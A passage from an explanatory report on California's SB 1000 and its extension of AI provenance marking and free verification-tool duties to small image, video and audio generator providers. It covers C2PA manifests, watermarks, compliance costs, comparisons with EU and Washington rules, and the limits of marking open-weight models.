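A company could give an image generator to 100,000 employees without making it public. If it adds the same generator to its customer website, the company becomes a covered provider. Similarly, a university demo behind a login for one research group is probably private until the group posts an open link.

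#### Sales to businesses

Companies that sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests directly, asked for their own exemption. TechNet, the technology trade association, told the Assembly privacy committee in June that it wanted a "clear exemption for business-to-business uses". It argued that without one, a provider might be liable for content that its business customers generate and that it neither knows about nor controls. The legislature did not add the exemption.

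TechNet's request for an exemption suggests that the industry expected the Act to reach business sales, although a trade association may ask for one simply to be safe. The Act's text is less clear. A service open to any business with a credit card is publicly accessible in much the same sense as a wholesaler's shop, but it is harder to say that of a model that three companies use under individually negotiated contracts.

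The argument for the exemption was not very strong, because a provider can mark every picture automatically without knowing what is in it. TechNet's point about what customers do later was stronger, since a provider can't stop a customer from removing the marks. However, the enacted Act doesn't require the provider to monitor licensees.

A broad exemption would also have left a large gap in the law's coverage. Many consumer apps get their pictures from a business API. If the API's owner were exempt and the app's developer did not count as producing a system, nobody would have to mark those pictures.

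### How many developers are affected?

*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* puts the number of providers covered under the old threshold at "maybe a dozen companies", all with compliance departments and a working version of the C2PA standard. The post gives no source or method for this guess, which is the only available figure.

The guess is probably too low, at least on the wording of the old definition. That definition included text systems, so it covered popular chatbots that don't generate images. It may also have covered some nudification sites. The Assembly committee took its count of visits to those sites from California's 2024 lawsuit against their operators. If 30 sites had shared the visits equally, each would have had over 1.1 million a month.

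The number of covered providers today is much harder to estimate, and the legislature removed the threshold without trying to estimate it. An estimate would naturally start with public sites where developers share models, such as Hugging Face, but counting their image, video and audio models would not give the number of covered providers. One person may publish dozens of models, and several people may post the same model in different file formats. A listing also doesn't show whether a model works or whether its author has already built in a marking function.

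The treatment of add-on files could change the total more than anything else. Suppose a hypothetical site lists 100,000 image, video and audio entries. Half are copies or format conversions, and the other half come from 10,000 people who have published five entries each. Suppose also that 8,000 of these people have published only add-on files. The site then accounts for 10,000 covered providers if the Act is read to include add-on files, and 2,000 if it is not.

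A count of generative media startups would include firms that run their own models privately and never appear on a download site. But it would miss hobbyists and university laboratories, and it would include companies whose status under the act is uncertain because they only build apps on other firms' models.

Neither method would find the small anonymous websites that most worried lawmakers. Their owners have good reasons to stay off lists of startups, and they can download an open-weight model without publishing their own version.

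Any count would also have to be worldwide, because a developer in Seoul or Lagos meets the definition if Californians can download its model. The newly covered group must be far larger than the old one, since uploading a single file can now be enough to bring a developer under the law, and many of these developers have probably never had a reason to read a California statute.

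## What must a small provider now do?

A small provider that runs its own image, video or audio service has two main duties. It must include a latent disclosure in what its system creates or alters, and it must offer the public a free tool for checking that disclosure. Both duties have applied since 30 September 2026. A provider may send users to another organisation's tool instead of building its own, but none of the best-known tools clearly meets every condition for a newcomer.

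### What the disclosure must contain

The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, give the time and date, state whether the system created or altered the content, and include a unique identifier. Under the chaptered text on CalMatters, the provider can write this information into the file or supply a link to a "permanent internet website" that displays it. A link suits watermarks, which can hold very little data. But the page has to stay online for as long as people might want to check the content, and a small provider may go out of business before then.

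The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with the provider's verification tool, and comply or interoperate with "widely recognized industry standards". The Act doesn't name a standard, but C2PA's is the obvious choice. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), it supports the common image, video and audio formats, and LinkedIn and YouTube already display its data.

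The words "to the extent it is technically feasible" open section 22757.3(a) and qualify the whole duty. SB 942 had attached similar words to individual conditions, including the one on durability. A provider can therefore argue that it doesn't have to do what is technically impossible, such as making a mark that survives every attack. It would struggle to argue that marking was too expensive, because the phrase refers to technology, not cost. The Act also leaves open whose technical ability counts. A hobbyist would have to match OpenAI if the test is what the best-equipped companies can do, but if the test is what the particular provider can do, less competent developers would have a lighter duty than skilled ones.

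A visible caption would almost certainly not count as "latent", even though the Act no longer defines the word. The findings at the start of SB 1000 mention "manifest and latent provenance information" as different things, so the legislature still had the old distinction in mind.

A provider owes no disclosure when its system makes only "minor modifications", which the Act limits to:

- changes to brightness, contrast, colour or saturation;
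- sharpening;
- cropping, scaling and file resizing;
- conversion to another file format;
- denoising, and removal of background noise from audio.

Any other change, however trivial, needs a mark. Rotation isn't on the list, so under the strict wording an AI editor that turns a sideways photograph upright has to mark the result as altered.

The exception also leaves a gap, which WITNESS pointed out in its August letter. C2PA data is tied to the exact contents of a file, so cropping a marked picture breaks the connection. The Act doesn't require a new mark after a crop or specify what should happen to the old one. WITNESS wanted the provider's system to generate an updated disclosure linked to the original, but the enacted text doesn't include this. A cautious provider will do it anyway, because otherwise its own cropping tool can ruin a mark that is supposed to be permanent.

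### What the verification tool must do

Section 22757.2 covers the tool, and it has no feasibility clause.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Access | Free and open to the public, with reasonable limits to protect security or prevent malicious use |
| Purpose | Lets people assess whether the provider's system created or altered an image, video or recording |
| Input | Accepts an upload or a link to online content |
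| Output | Shows any system provenance data in the file, such as the type of system that made it |
| Personal information in the file | Stays hidden unless the person concerned has expressly agreed to its display |
| Other software | People can use the tool without visiting the provider's website, for instance through an API |
| Feedback | The provider collects comments on how well the tool works and uses the relevant ones to improve it |
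| Data collected | Only what is strictly necessary to comply, plus contact details from users who opt in |

It is unclear whether a tool has to accept both uploads and links. The Act requires a tool that "allows a user to upload content or provide a uniform resource locator". The choice seems to be the user's, so accepting both is safer.

The permission to limit access is useful because an unlimited tool can help people remove watermarks. Someone could alter a picture slightly, check it, and repeat until the tool no longer detected the watermark. A cap on the number of checks per hour slows this down without stopping ordinary users.

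The easiest way to follow the privacy rules is to leave personal information out of the mark. OpenAI's marks, for example, contain no details about the user or the prompt, and the company doesn't store the files that people submit for checking unless the law requires it. But if a company can match a mark's unique identifier to a customer's account, the identifier may itself count as personal information, which the detection tool must not reveal. Using a random number as the identifier and storing it apart from account records reduces this risk.

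A provider that puts a customer's name in the mark must get the customer's express consent before its tool displays the name. It must first warn the customer that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation.

### How C2PA marks a file

C2PA calls its record of a file's history a "manifest" or, for the general public, a "Content Credential". The technique described in C2PA's explainer works roughly as follows:

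1. The provider's software writes short statements about the picture, such as which program made it and when. One field indicates whether an AI system did the work.
2. The software calculates a hash of the file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different number. The calculation skips the space set aside for the manifest, since a manifest can't contain a hash of itself.
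3. The software also hashes the statements, gathers all the hashes in one record, and signs that record with a private key that only the provider holds.
4. The software puts the signed manifest in the file, usually adding a few kilobytes.

To check the picture, another program calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then tests the signature with the provider's public key, which comes in a certificate that names the key's owner. If someone has changed the picture or the statements, at least one of these checks fails.

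This proves that nobody has altered the file since someone signed it, but a forger could make a certificate in the startup's name and produce an intact signature. The checker therefore also looks for the signer on a trust list. C2PA's guidance calls a file "valid" if its record is intact, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also comes from an authority on C2PA's list. A trusted file's record can still contain false statements, because an approved signer can make a mistake or lie.

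Certificates expire, so the software can also get a signed time-stamp from an outside service. This lets a checker confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the provider used it.

#### Getting onto the trust list

Free software can create a manifest, but the certificate issuer DigiCert (2026) warns that the software alone won't produce trusted signatures. The product must first pass C2PA's conformance programme. Applicants sign a legal agreement and document how their product generates and protects its keys, according to *C2PA conformance program* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that publishes free C2PA software.

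By 14 May 2026, about 11 months after the programme opened, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warned of a queue. A startup that became a covered provider on 30 September could not expect a trusted certificate that day.

The Act doesn't require a trust-listed certificate, and its rules for providers don't mention certificates or trust lists. C2PA's *FAQs* confirm that anyone may use the specification without joining the organisation. A startup can therefore sign with another certificate while it waits for a trust-listed one, and argue that its marks follow a recognised standard. But other people's checking tools will treat the signer as unknown.

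### Why attached data may not be enough

A manifest attached to a file is probably not enough on its own to meet the durability condition. The signature makes tampering detectable, but removing the whole manifest takes no skill. C2PA warns in its own guidance that exporting a picture from some programs can remove it by accident.

A hidden watermark can restore the connection. It typically carries an identifier, while the full manifest sits in an online store. When a program finds a picture without a manifest, it can follow the recovery procedure in C2PA's specification:

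1. It reads the identifier from the watermark, using a method on C2PA's list of supported watermarks.
2. It sends the identifier and the name of the method to the online store.
3. It downloads the matching manifest.
4. It compares the picture's "fingerprint" with one recorded earlier. A fingerprint is a numerical summary of how a picture looks, and it should change little when someone resizes the picture.

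The specification makes comparing fingerprints optional, but the comparison guards against a serious trick. Someone could discredit a genuine photograph by copying a watermark onto it from an AI-made picture. The program would then retrieve the AI-made picture's authentic manifest, and only the mismatched fingerprints would reveal the problem.

A provider that uses only attached data would find it hard to argue that nothing better was technically feasible, because others already do better. OpenAI puts both a manifest and a watermark in images from ChatGPT, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* agrees with critics that either method alone may not be enough.

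A watermark is harder to remove than a manifest, but it has little room for the provider's name, the system's version and the time unless it links to a fuller record. It may also work only with its developer's detector, which weakens the argument that it follows an industry standard. Large companies face the same difficulty. OpenAI, for example, marks ChatGPT's audio with a watermark but no manifest.

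Even the leading watermarks are not permanent. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reported that Google's detector missed an AI-made image after someone photographed it on a screen. It also cited a Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool failed to identify some of Meta's own images once they were cropped. Probably nobody could meet the "extraordinarily difficult to remove" standard without the feasibility clause that precedes it. Because of that clause, a provider that combines a signed manifest with a good watermark has a strong case that it complies.

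### Can a provider use someone else's tool?

Section 22757.2(e) lets a provider direct users to a third party's verification tool. The tool must comply with the section, be compatible with the provider's latent disclosures, and be "clearly and conspicuously accessible" through the interface of the provider's system. The provider can meet the last requirement itself with a prominent link beside each picture, but the first two depend on what tools exist.

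Most company tools don't help a small provider, because they detect only their owners' marks. OpenAI's tool meets almost all of the Act's requirements, including a free API, but isn't designed to recognise other companies' pictures. Meta's and TikTok's detectors have the same limitation. Google's watermark, SynthID, covers a few outside companies, but Google is unlikely to add a three-person company. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

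C2PA data is more promising because any compatible program can read it. The best-known reader is C2PA Verify, a free website that accepts uploads, as well as links if the site hosting the picture allows other websites to fetch it. However, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the Verify tool* describes no API, and it lists the author among the details that Verify may display. Showing the author could break the Act's rule on personal information if the author hasn't given the required consent.

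Verify may comply even without an API. The Act requires "technology, including an application programming interface", that lets people use the tool without visiting *the covered provider's* website. A provider could argue that Verify meets this requirement automatically because it is on a third party's site, especially as other software can open it with a picture's address already filled in. But this reading makes the requirement meaningless for third-party tools, and a court may decide that the legislature wanted a real API.

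Verify may also label a newcomer "Unrecognized", which it does when the signer's certificate isn't on its list of known ones. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* page, Verify still uses an interim list that closed to new certificates on 1 January 2026, so a startup could pass the conformance programme and still appear unrecognised. But C2PA's July guidance describes Verify's results in terms of the new trust list, so the page may be out of date. A provider should test one of its own files before relying on Verify.

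Other C2PA readers have different gaps. Sightengine's *Check C2PA Content Credentials* is free and needs no account, but it handles only images. It also displays GPS data, which could reveal where someone lives. It can report that a manifest mentions a watermark but can't confirm that the watermark is there. Adobe's Inspect, still in beta, accepts screenshots as well as files. IPTC's *Origin Verify verification tool* checks signatures against a list of news publishers, so it would not recognize an image generator's signature as trusted. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported in May that Google had added C2PA checks to its Gemini assistant. Gemini might therefore read a small provider's manifest, but not a watermark that Google doesn't support.

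| Tool | Could it read a small provider's mark? | Main doubt under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA Verify | Yes, if the manifest is still attached | No documented API; may show an author's name; may not recognise new signers |
| Sightengine | Yes, for images with a manifest | No video or audio; displays location data |
| Adobe Inspect | Probably, if the manifest is still attached | Still in beta; may not find a stripped file's record |
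| Google Gemini | Possibly, if the manifest is still attached | Can't read most other companies' watermarks |
| OpenAI, Meta and TikTok detectors | No | Each looks for its owner's marks |
| IPTC Origin Verify | Not in a useful way | Recognises only listed news publishers |

On a strict reading, then, none of these tools clearly qualifies for a startup that uses both a manifest and a watermark. On a generous reading, Verify might qualify for a startup that uses only a manifest, but that startup has a weaker argument that its mark is durable. Adding a less common watermark makes the mark harder to remove, but fewer outside tools can then read all of it.

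A small provider may be better off running its own simple tool. The tool has to recognise only the provider's own marks, and it can do so without a trust list because the provider knows its own key. Verify's source code is public, but it uses an outdated software library, and the Initiative recommends a newer one for new projects.

Large providers haven't set a high standard. In August, when the user threshold still applied, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 of them for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that identified every test image from that provider's own system. Some of the seven might now be able to rely on a third party's tool, which SB 1000 has expressly allowed since the end of September.

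### One picture, from prompt to verified file

Fernhill is an invented startup with three employees and 20,000 monthly users, a fiftieth of the old threshold. Its website makes illustrations with Fernhill Draw 2.1, an open-weight image model that the company fine-tuned on landscape paintings. Fernhill runs the model on its own servers, so it controls every picture before a user receives it. The original developer's marking code isn't enough, because it would label the pictures with the wrong company and version.

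At 2:05 p.m. on 3 December 2026, a user types "a lighthouse in a storm". The model produces the picture, which the server holds in memory. The server generates a random identifier and hides it in the pixels as a watermark. It has to do this before hashing the picture, because adding the watermark later would change the pixels and the hash would no longer match.

Next, the server builds the manifest.

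| Required information | What Fernhill records |
|---|---|
| Provider's name | "Fernhill", in both the signing certificate and a separate statement |
| System and version | "Fernhill_Draw/2.1" |
| Time and date | 3 December 2026, 14:05, with a time-stamp from an outside service |
| Unique identifier | The same random number as in the watermark |
| Created or altered | "Created", with a code meaning that a trained AI system made the picture |

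Two of these entries look odd because they work around how Verify displays names. Verify cuts off a program's name at the first space and turns underscores and slashes into spaces, so "Fernhill Draw 2.1" would appear as "Fernhill", while "Fernhill_Draw/2.1" appears correctly. Fernhill states its name twice because Verify doesn't display the name in a certificate it doesn't recognise, and the company is still waiting for a trusted one.

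The server calculates the hash, signs the manifest and inserts it in the file. It also saves a copy of the manifest, with the picture's fingerprint, under the random identifier. The manifest contains neither the prompt nor the user's account name. The user then sees the picture with "Download" and "Check a picture" buttons underneath.

If the user uploads the downloaded file to Fernhill's tool, the hash matches, the signature verifies against Fernhill's key, and the tool displays the system's name, the version and the time.

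Suppose instead that the user posts the picture on a small forum that strips attached data. Someone takes a screenshot, adds a caption about a real shipwreck, and shares it. A journalist who suspects that the picture came from Fernhill uploads the screenshot to the company's tool. The tool finds no manifest, but it reads the identifier in the watermark and retrieves the saved copy. The hash doesn't match because the screenshot is a new file. But the screenshot's fingerprint is close to that of the saved copy, so the tool reports that the picture very probably came from Fernhill Draw 2.1 on 3 December.

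If the screenshot had been too small or too heavily compressed, the tool might have found nothing. It should then report "no Fernhill mark found" and not "this picture is real". The journalist also has to know which company's tool to try.

The original user returns to Fernhill's website and asks the system to add a rowing boat. This is more than a minor modification, so the new file needs a new mark, which describes the picture as altered and lists the earlier version as its source. When the user crops the new picture to a square, the Act requires no further mark. Fernhill's software signs the cropped file anyway and links it to the previous manifest, so the next person who checks it sees an intact record.

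## What does compliance cost a startup or a volunteer project?

No published study appears to measure what SB 1000 costs providers, so any total is an estimate. The parts with a known price are cheap. The basic software is free, at least one company gives away signing certificates, and adding watermarks to a million pictures costs a few dollars in computing time. Most of the burden is people's time. On the assumptions set out below, a three-person startup would spend $5,500 to $53,500 in the first year, and a volunteer would spend 27 to 180 hours.

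### Published prices and measured costs

C2PA charges no licence fee for its standard. According to its FAQs, each issuer sets its own certificate prices. The FAQs list no separate charge for the conformance programme.

At least one issuer, SSL.com, charges nothing for a basic certificate. SSL.com's Grove announced in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates* that the company gives one-year certificates to products that have passed the programme. Each product needs its own certificate, according to SSL.com's *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*. The programme still takes staff time, and DigiCert compares it to product certification.

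The free certificate includes 10,000 time-stamps a year. Fernhill, the invented startup, has 20,000 users. If each makes 20 pictures a month, the total is 400,000 a month, which would use up the year's allowance in less than a day. Fernhill could record the time itself instead, because the Act requires a time and date but not independent proof of them.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) measures the cost of watermarking by timing freely available programs on rented Amazon servers and converting the times into dollars. Some of the programs run faster on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that also runs image generators.

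| Content | Program | Cost on a GPU | Cost on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million one-megapixel pictures | PixelSeal | $2.60 | $53 |
| One million one-megapixel pictures | TrustMark-Q | $18 | $14 |
| 1,000 hours of audio | AudioSeal | $4.90 | $10 |
| One hour of high-definition video | PixelSeal | $0.97 | Not measured |

These figures assume that the server is always busy, and they leave out storage and data transfer. A small provider would pay mainly for time when the server is idle. Marking Fernhill's pictures with TrustMark-Q would take an ordinary server about 31 hours a month, which costs about $5. Keeping that server on all year costs about $1,500, or $125 a month.

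The cheapest program may not be the right one. After ordinary JPEG compression, PixelSeal's decoder recovered the complete hidden message from only 77% of test pictures at the default strength, while TrustMark-Q, which includes error correction, recovered it from all of them. A partial message is enough to confirm a suspected match, but a tool that looks up an unknown picture by its identifier needs the complete message.

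TrustMark-Q could not recover the message after the researchers cropped a picture to half its width and height. For 8 of the 85 unmarked pictures, it also reported a mark in at least one version, so Fernhill's tool should check that any identifier it reads matches a saved record.

Audio is harder because AudioSeal's message has only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, which is too few for a busy voice service to give every clip a unique identifier. The service would have to put the identifier in attached data or find another method, and either could take more of a developer's time.

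### A budget for the startup

The two budgets below assume that a developer costs $100 an hour and a lawyer $500. The hours are guesses. A developer who gives much of the coding to an AI agent might need far fewer hours, but someone still has to read the law and test the result.

In the low budget, Fernhill adds a signed manifest without a watermark, uses a certificate that isn't on C2PA's trust list, and links to C2PA Verify. In the high budget, it adds a watermark, builds its own verification tool with an API, and passes the conformance programme.

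| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| **One-off costs** | | |
| Adding the marks | 30 hours: $3,000 | 120 hours: $12,000 |
| Verification tool | 5 hours: $500 | 120 hours: $12,000 |
| Conformance programme | $0 | 60 hours: $6,000 |
| Legal advice | 2 hours: $1,000 | 20 hours: $10,000 |
| *One-off total* | *$4,500* | *$40,000* |
| **Yearly costs** | | |
| Maintenance and user feedback | 10 hours: $1,000 | 80 hours: $8,000 |
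| Server for watermarks and checking | $0 | $1,500 |
| Certificate and extra time-stamps | $0 | $2,000 |
| Legal updates | $0 | 4 hours: $2,000 |
| *Yearly total* | *$1,000* | *$13,500* |
| **First year** | **$5,500** | **$53,500** |

The $2,000 for time-stamps is the weakest guess, because Grove gives no price for going beyond the free allowance. Storage adds little to the cost. If each saved manifest takes five kilobytes, a year's worth fits in 24 gigabytes, although Fernhill has to keep the old records too.

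Much of the gap between the two budgets comes from uncertainty about the law. The low budget is enough only if a manifest alone counts as durable and Verify counts as a compliant tool, and both are doubtful. But a careful startup could spend less than $40,000 up front by adding both marks, building a plain tool and skipping the conformance programme, which the Act doesn't require. With 60 hours for the marks, 40 for the tool and five hours of legal advice, the one-off cost would be $12,500.

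### A budget for the volunteer

Suppose an unpaid maintainer has fine-tuned an image model and runs a free online demo with 200 monthly users. Compliance would mostly take the maintainer's spare time, so this table lists hours and cash separately. It covers the demo, whose software the maintainer controls, but not copies of the model that other people download. The low and high versions follow the same approaches as the startup's, but neither includes the conformance programme.

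| Task | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the law | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Adding the marks | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| Verification tool | 2 hours | 60 hours |
| Legal advice | None | $1,000 |
| *One-off total* | *22 hours* | *140 hours and $1,000* |
| Yearly maintenance | 5 hours | 40 hours |
| Yearly server cost | None | $1,500 |
| **First year** | **27 hours** | **180 hours and $2,500** |

Estimates of the work range from a few weekends to more than four weeks full-time. At the high end, the maintainer also faces a bill that they can't pass on to customers. Many volunteers would probably take the demo down instead.

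### Is the cost low?

Senator Becker argued for removing the threshold partly on the grounds that provenance standards cost little to implement. Published figures for software and computing costs support this. Watermarking a picture costs at most a few thousandths of a cent, and watermarking a ten-second video costs about a quarter of a cent.

The burden of full compliance depends on the provider's size. If each of Fernhill's three employees costs $150,000 a year, first-year compliance costs about 1% of payroll in the low budget, which is a nuisance, and 12% in the high one, which could delay a product.

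Most of these costs are fixed, so small services pay far more per user. This table shows the startup's first-year budget divided by its number of monthly users.

| Monthly users | Low budget, per user | High budget, per user |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $110 | $1,070 |
| 1,000 | $5.50 | $53.50 |
| 20,000 | $0.28 | $2.68 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.006 | $0.06 |

The last row of the high budget assumes three servers instead of one, with other costs unchanged. In practice, a service with a million users would probably spend more on time-stamps and support, but its cost per user would still be tiny. A service with fifty users would be unlikely to choose the high budget, but even the low one costs more per user than many people would pay for the service.

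### How many generators already mark their output?

The added cost is smaller for providers that already mark their output. The most detailed evidence on marking comes from *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), in which Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators. They chose most from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and the rest from popular models and demos on Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each generator, then checked the files, documentation and any published code for machine-readable marks.

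They found marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of those marked only some of their images. The results differed sharply depending on where the provider got its model.

| Source of the model | Systems tested | Systems with marks |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another company's model, reached through an API | 15 | 6 |
| A model or demo hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
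| An undisclosed model under the provider's own brand | 15 | 3 |

This suggests that small providers mark images less often, although the researchers didn't sort the systems by number of users. The providers with their own models were mostly well-funded companies. Among those using another company's API, only Microsoft's Bing, Canva and Mistral's Le Chat marked every test image, and all three are commercial products. The smallest services rarely appear at the top of search results, so the study probably missed most of them, and their rate could be even lower.

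Many of the marks would also fall short of California's standard. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and only five of those followed C2PA's standard. Eight used a watermark, including one that also used metadata. The providers of six of those eight didn't mention the watermark. The researchers found it with the free detector for a watermarking program used in popular open models, so some small providers may have been marking images without knowing it. But a watermark inherited from an open model doesn't necessarily contain the provider's name or the other details that California requires.

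*AI Watermarking* (2026) identifies only three companies, Google, Meta and Amazon, that had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. That count may be too low, because Rijsbosch and colleagues had already found an invisible watermark in Stability AI's DreamStudio.

Large providers have since made progress. On 21 September 2026, nine days before California's threshold ended, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Runway, for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Fifteen contained machine-readable signs of AI origin. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. This was a small test of leading products, so it doesn't show whether small providers have caught up. Neither study tested stand-alone audio generators.

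The same test suggests that a provider choosing the low budget gives up some durability. When the researchers uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, the platforms removed most of the attached provenance data, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers detect generally survived. A manifest should become more useful in January 2027, when California's rules for large platforms start.

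### What do the same developers owe in Europe and Washington?

A startup with European users had to do much of this work anyway. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explained. An older system like Fernhill's had to comply with California's requirement about nine weeks before the European one.

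Washington passed a similar law in March 2026 that included the user threshold California later dropped. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) covers only systems with more than a million monthly users.

| | California | European Union | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Fernhill covered? | Yes | Yes, if it offers the service there | No |
| Start date | 30 September 2026 for small providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | 1 February 2027 |
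| What the mark must show | Provider, system and version, time, identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | That AI generated or manipulated the content | That the provider's system created or materially altered the content |
| Does the law take cost into account? | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| Free verification tool | Required | Not mentioned in Article 50, though the EU's code of practice covers detection | Not required |

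#### Europe

Article 50 of the EU AI Act gives small providers some flexibility because it requires marks to be effective and robust only as far as technically feasible, taking into account the "costs of implementation". California's feasibility clause refers only to technology, so a startup that can't afford a better watermark has a stronger defence in Europe.

European providers can also follow a code of practice, which *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes as a voluntary set of practical steps. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the code adequate for demonstrating compliance. California's Act has no standard that offers the same assurance, which is one reason Fernhill's budget includes legal fees.

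For a startup that already follows the European rules, California adds two main tasks. It has to put more information in the mark and provide a verification tool that meets California's detailed conditions. It may also have to mark more edits. According to *Drowning in AI Slop*, the Commission's guidelines treat removing red eyes and levelling a horizon as standard edits. Neither is on California's list of minor modifications.

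If Fernhill had already added its marks for Europe, and had passed the conformance programme in the high case, the extra one-off cost for California might be:

| Extra work for California | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the missing information | 5 hours: $500 | 20 hours: $2,000 |
| Verification tool | $500 | $12,000 |
| Legal advice | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,000** | **$24,000** |

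That is 44% of the full one-off cost in the low budget and 60% in the high budget. An existing European checking tool would reduce it further.

A volunteer who publishes only model weights may save much less. Rijsbosch and colleagues read Article 50 of the AI Act as applying to complete systems, such as apps and websites, and not to the models inside them. California's Act probably covers someone who publishes a modified model without an app, so most of that person's burden would be new.

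The EU does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50. But GitHub says the code of practice lets open-source developers meet their responsibility for later users by describing good practice in their documentation. GitHub was campaigning for California to copy that approach, so it had an interest in presenting the European rule as lenient.

Developers who only build an app on another company's model, however, may face broader obligations in the EU than in California. It is unclear whether California's Act covers them, but Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that the EU's rule generally does. The EU also requires people and businesses that make deepfakes with AI to disclose this visibly, unless the use is purely personal.

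#### Washington

Washington's law adds nothing to Fernhill's costs unless the company grows fiftyfold. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026) records supporters' testimony that the bill "does not affect small businesses" and is modelled on California's law. Other testimony included a call for caution because California was still revising that law. Six months after Washington's governor signed the bill, California removed the threshold that Washington had copied.

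Washington's law is also lighter for large providers. It exempts business-to-business uses, which California declined to do, and it treats a common standard such as C2PA's as durable enough. A provider could therefore comply with a manifest alone, without the watermark and verification tool that make up much of the high budget in California. If Fernhill passed a million users, the marks it already makes for California would probably satisfy Washington too.

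## Can open-weight models comply, and what must the sites that host them do?

The publisher of an open-weight image, video or audio model can probably comply with the Act, but only because the marking duty applies "to the extent it is technically feasible". The publisher can supply marking software and train a watermark into the model, but neither step ensures that other people's copies will produce durable marks with all the required information.

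From 1 January 2027, sites that host open-weight models must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't put the required disclosures in the content it generates. By deleting the user threshold, SB 1000 extended this rule from the models of a few very large providers to almost every downloadable media generator.

### Why published weights are hard to mark

Fernhill, the invented startup, marks each picture on its own server before the user receives it. If Fernhill published its weights, people could run them in any compatible program, which might not include Fernhill's marking code. They might prefer such a program for reasons unrelated to the marks.

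*OpenMarkX* (2025) describes the same problem for text models. Someone who downloads the weights also chooses the decoder, the software that turns the model's calculations into words, so ordinary decoding produces marked text only if the mark is in the weights.

Signed C2PA manifests are even harder to supply, because signing requires a private key. If Fernhill included its key in the download, anyone could sign any file as Fernhill, so the signature would prove nothing. The user's program could sign with its own key, but Fernhill can't make it do so.

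Developers have more options with watermarks. Many image models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (2026) distinguishes two main ways of marking a picture during this process. Code can hide a pattern in the starting noise, but that code is separate from the model's weights. Alternatively, the developer can train the model's network or its image decoder to produce marked pictures, so that anyone who downloads the weights also gets the watermarking.

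However, a trained-in mark usually carries the same message in every picture. It can identify the provider and the system, but it can't give the time of creation or indicate whether the system created the picture or altered an existing one, because the developer fixed the message before anyone made the picture. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* gets around this by training a model to read the message from special words in the prompt. But a server has to add those words, so the method again depends on whoever runs the model.

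| | Manifest added by code | Watermark added by code | Watermark trained into the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in any compatible program? | No | No | Usually |
| Can give the time and a new identifier for each picture? | Yes | Yes, through a link | Usually not |
| Effect of fine-tuning the model | None, if the code still runs | Little, if the code still runs | Often weakens the mark |

### How well do trained-in marks last?

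Watermarks trained into a model survive many ordinary changes to a picture, but further training of the model can weaken them badly. Researchers usually report "bit accuracy", the share of the hidden message's ones and zeros that a detector reads correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

In *The Stable Signature* (2023), an early and influential design, researchers trained the image decoder to add the mark. They made 1,000 images with ten models, each carrying a different message, and altered the images before reading the marks. Bit accuracy stayed above 90% for every change except inpainting, which replaces part of the picture. It was below 100% even for unaltered images, mainly because very uniform pictures are hard to mark.

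Later designs hide the mark more deeply. *AngelFingerprint* (2026) changes only the weight values of Stable Diffusion 3 and adds no code or components, so the marked model has the same structure as an unmarked one. The mark appears in its pictures as a grid-like texture that is hard to see without close inspection.

Researchers have also made progress on LoRAs, the small add-on files that many hobbyists publish. *LoRA-Key* (2026) describes a mark that a developer trains once and can then combine with different add-on files. In tests that distorted the pictures but did not alter the model, an average of 97.85% of the mark's bits were read correctly for add-ons that teach a model new content, and 99.71% for those that teach it a style. A rival method, AuthenLoRA, averaged about 92% and 91%.

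Fine-tuning is a harder test, and it matters because people publish open models partly so that others can adapt them. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), researchers imitated a user tailoring a model to a particular subject by training two marked models, each on 50 unmarked photographs from one category. One was a diffusion model, which removes noise, and the other was an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece.

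The table shows their results and a calculation of what they would mean for a hypothetical 32-bit message. The last column estimates how often an *unmarked* picture would match the message equally well by chance, assuming each of its bits is a coin toss.

| Model and training | Bit accuracy | Bits that match, out of 32 | Unmarked pictures that match as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, gentle | 82% | 26 | 1 in 3,700 |
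| Autoregressive, gentle | 76% | 24 | 1 in 290 |
| Diffusion, aggressive | 70% | 22 | 1 in 40 |
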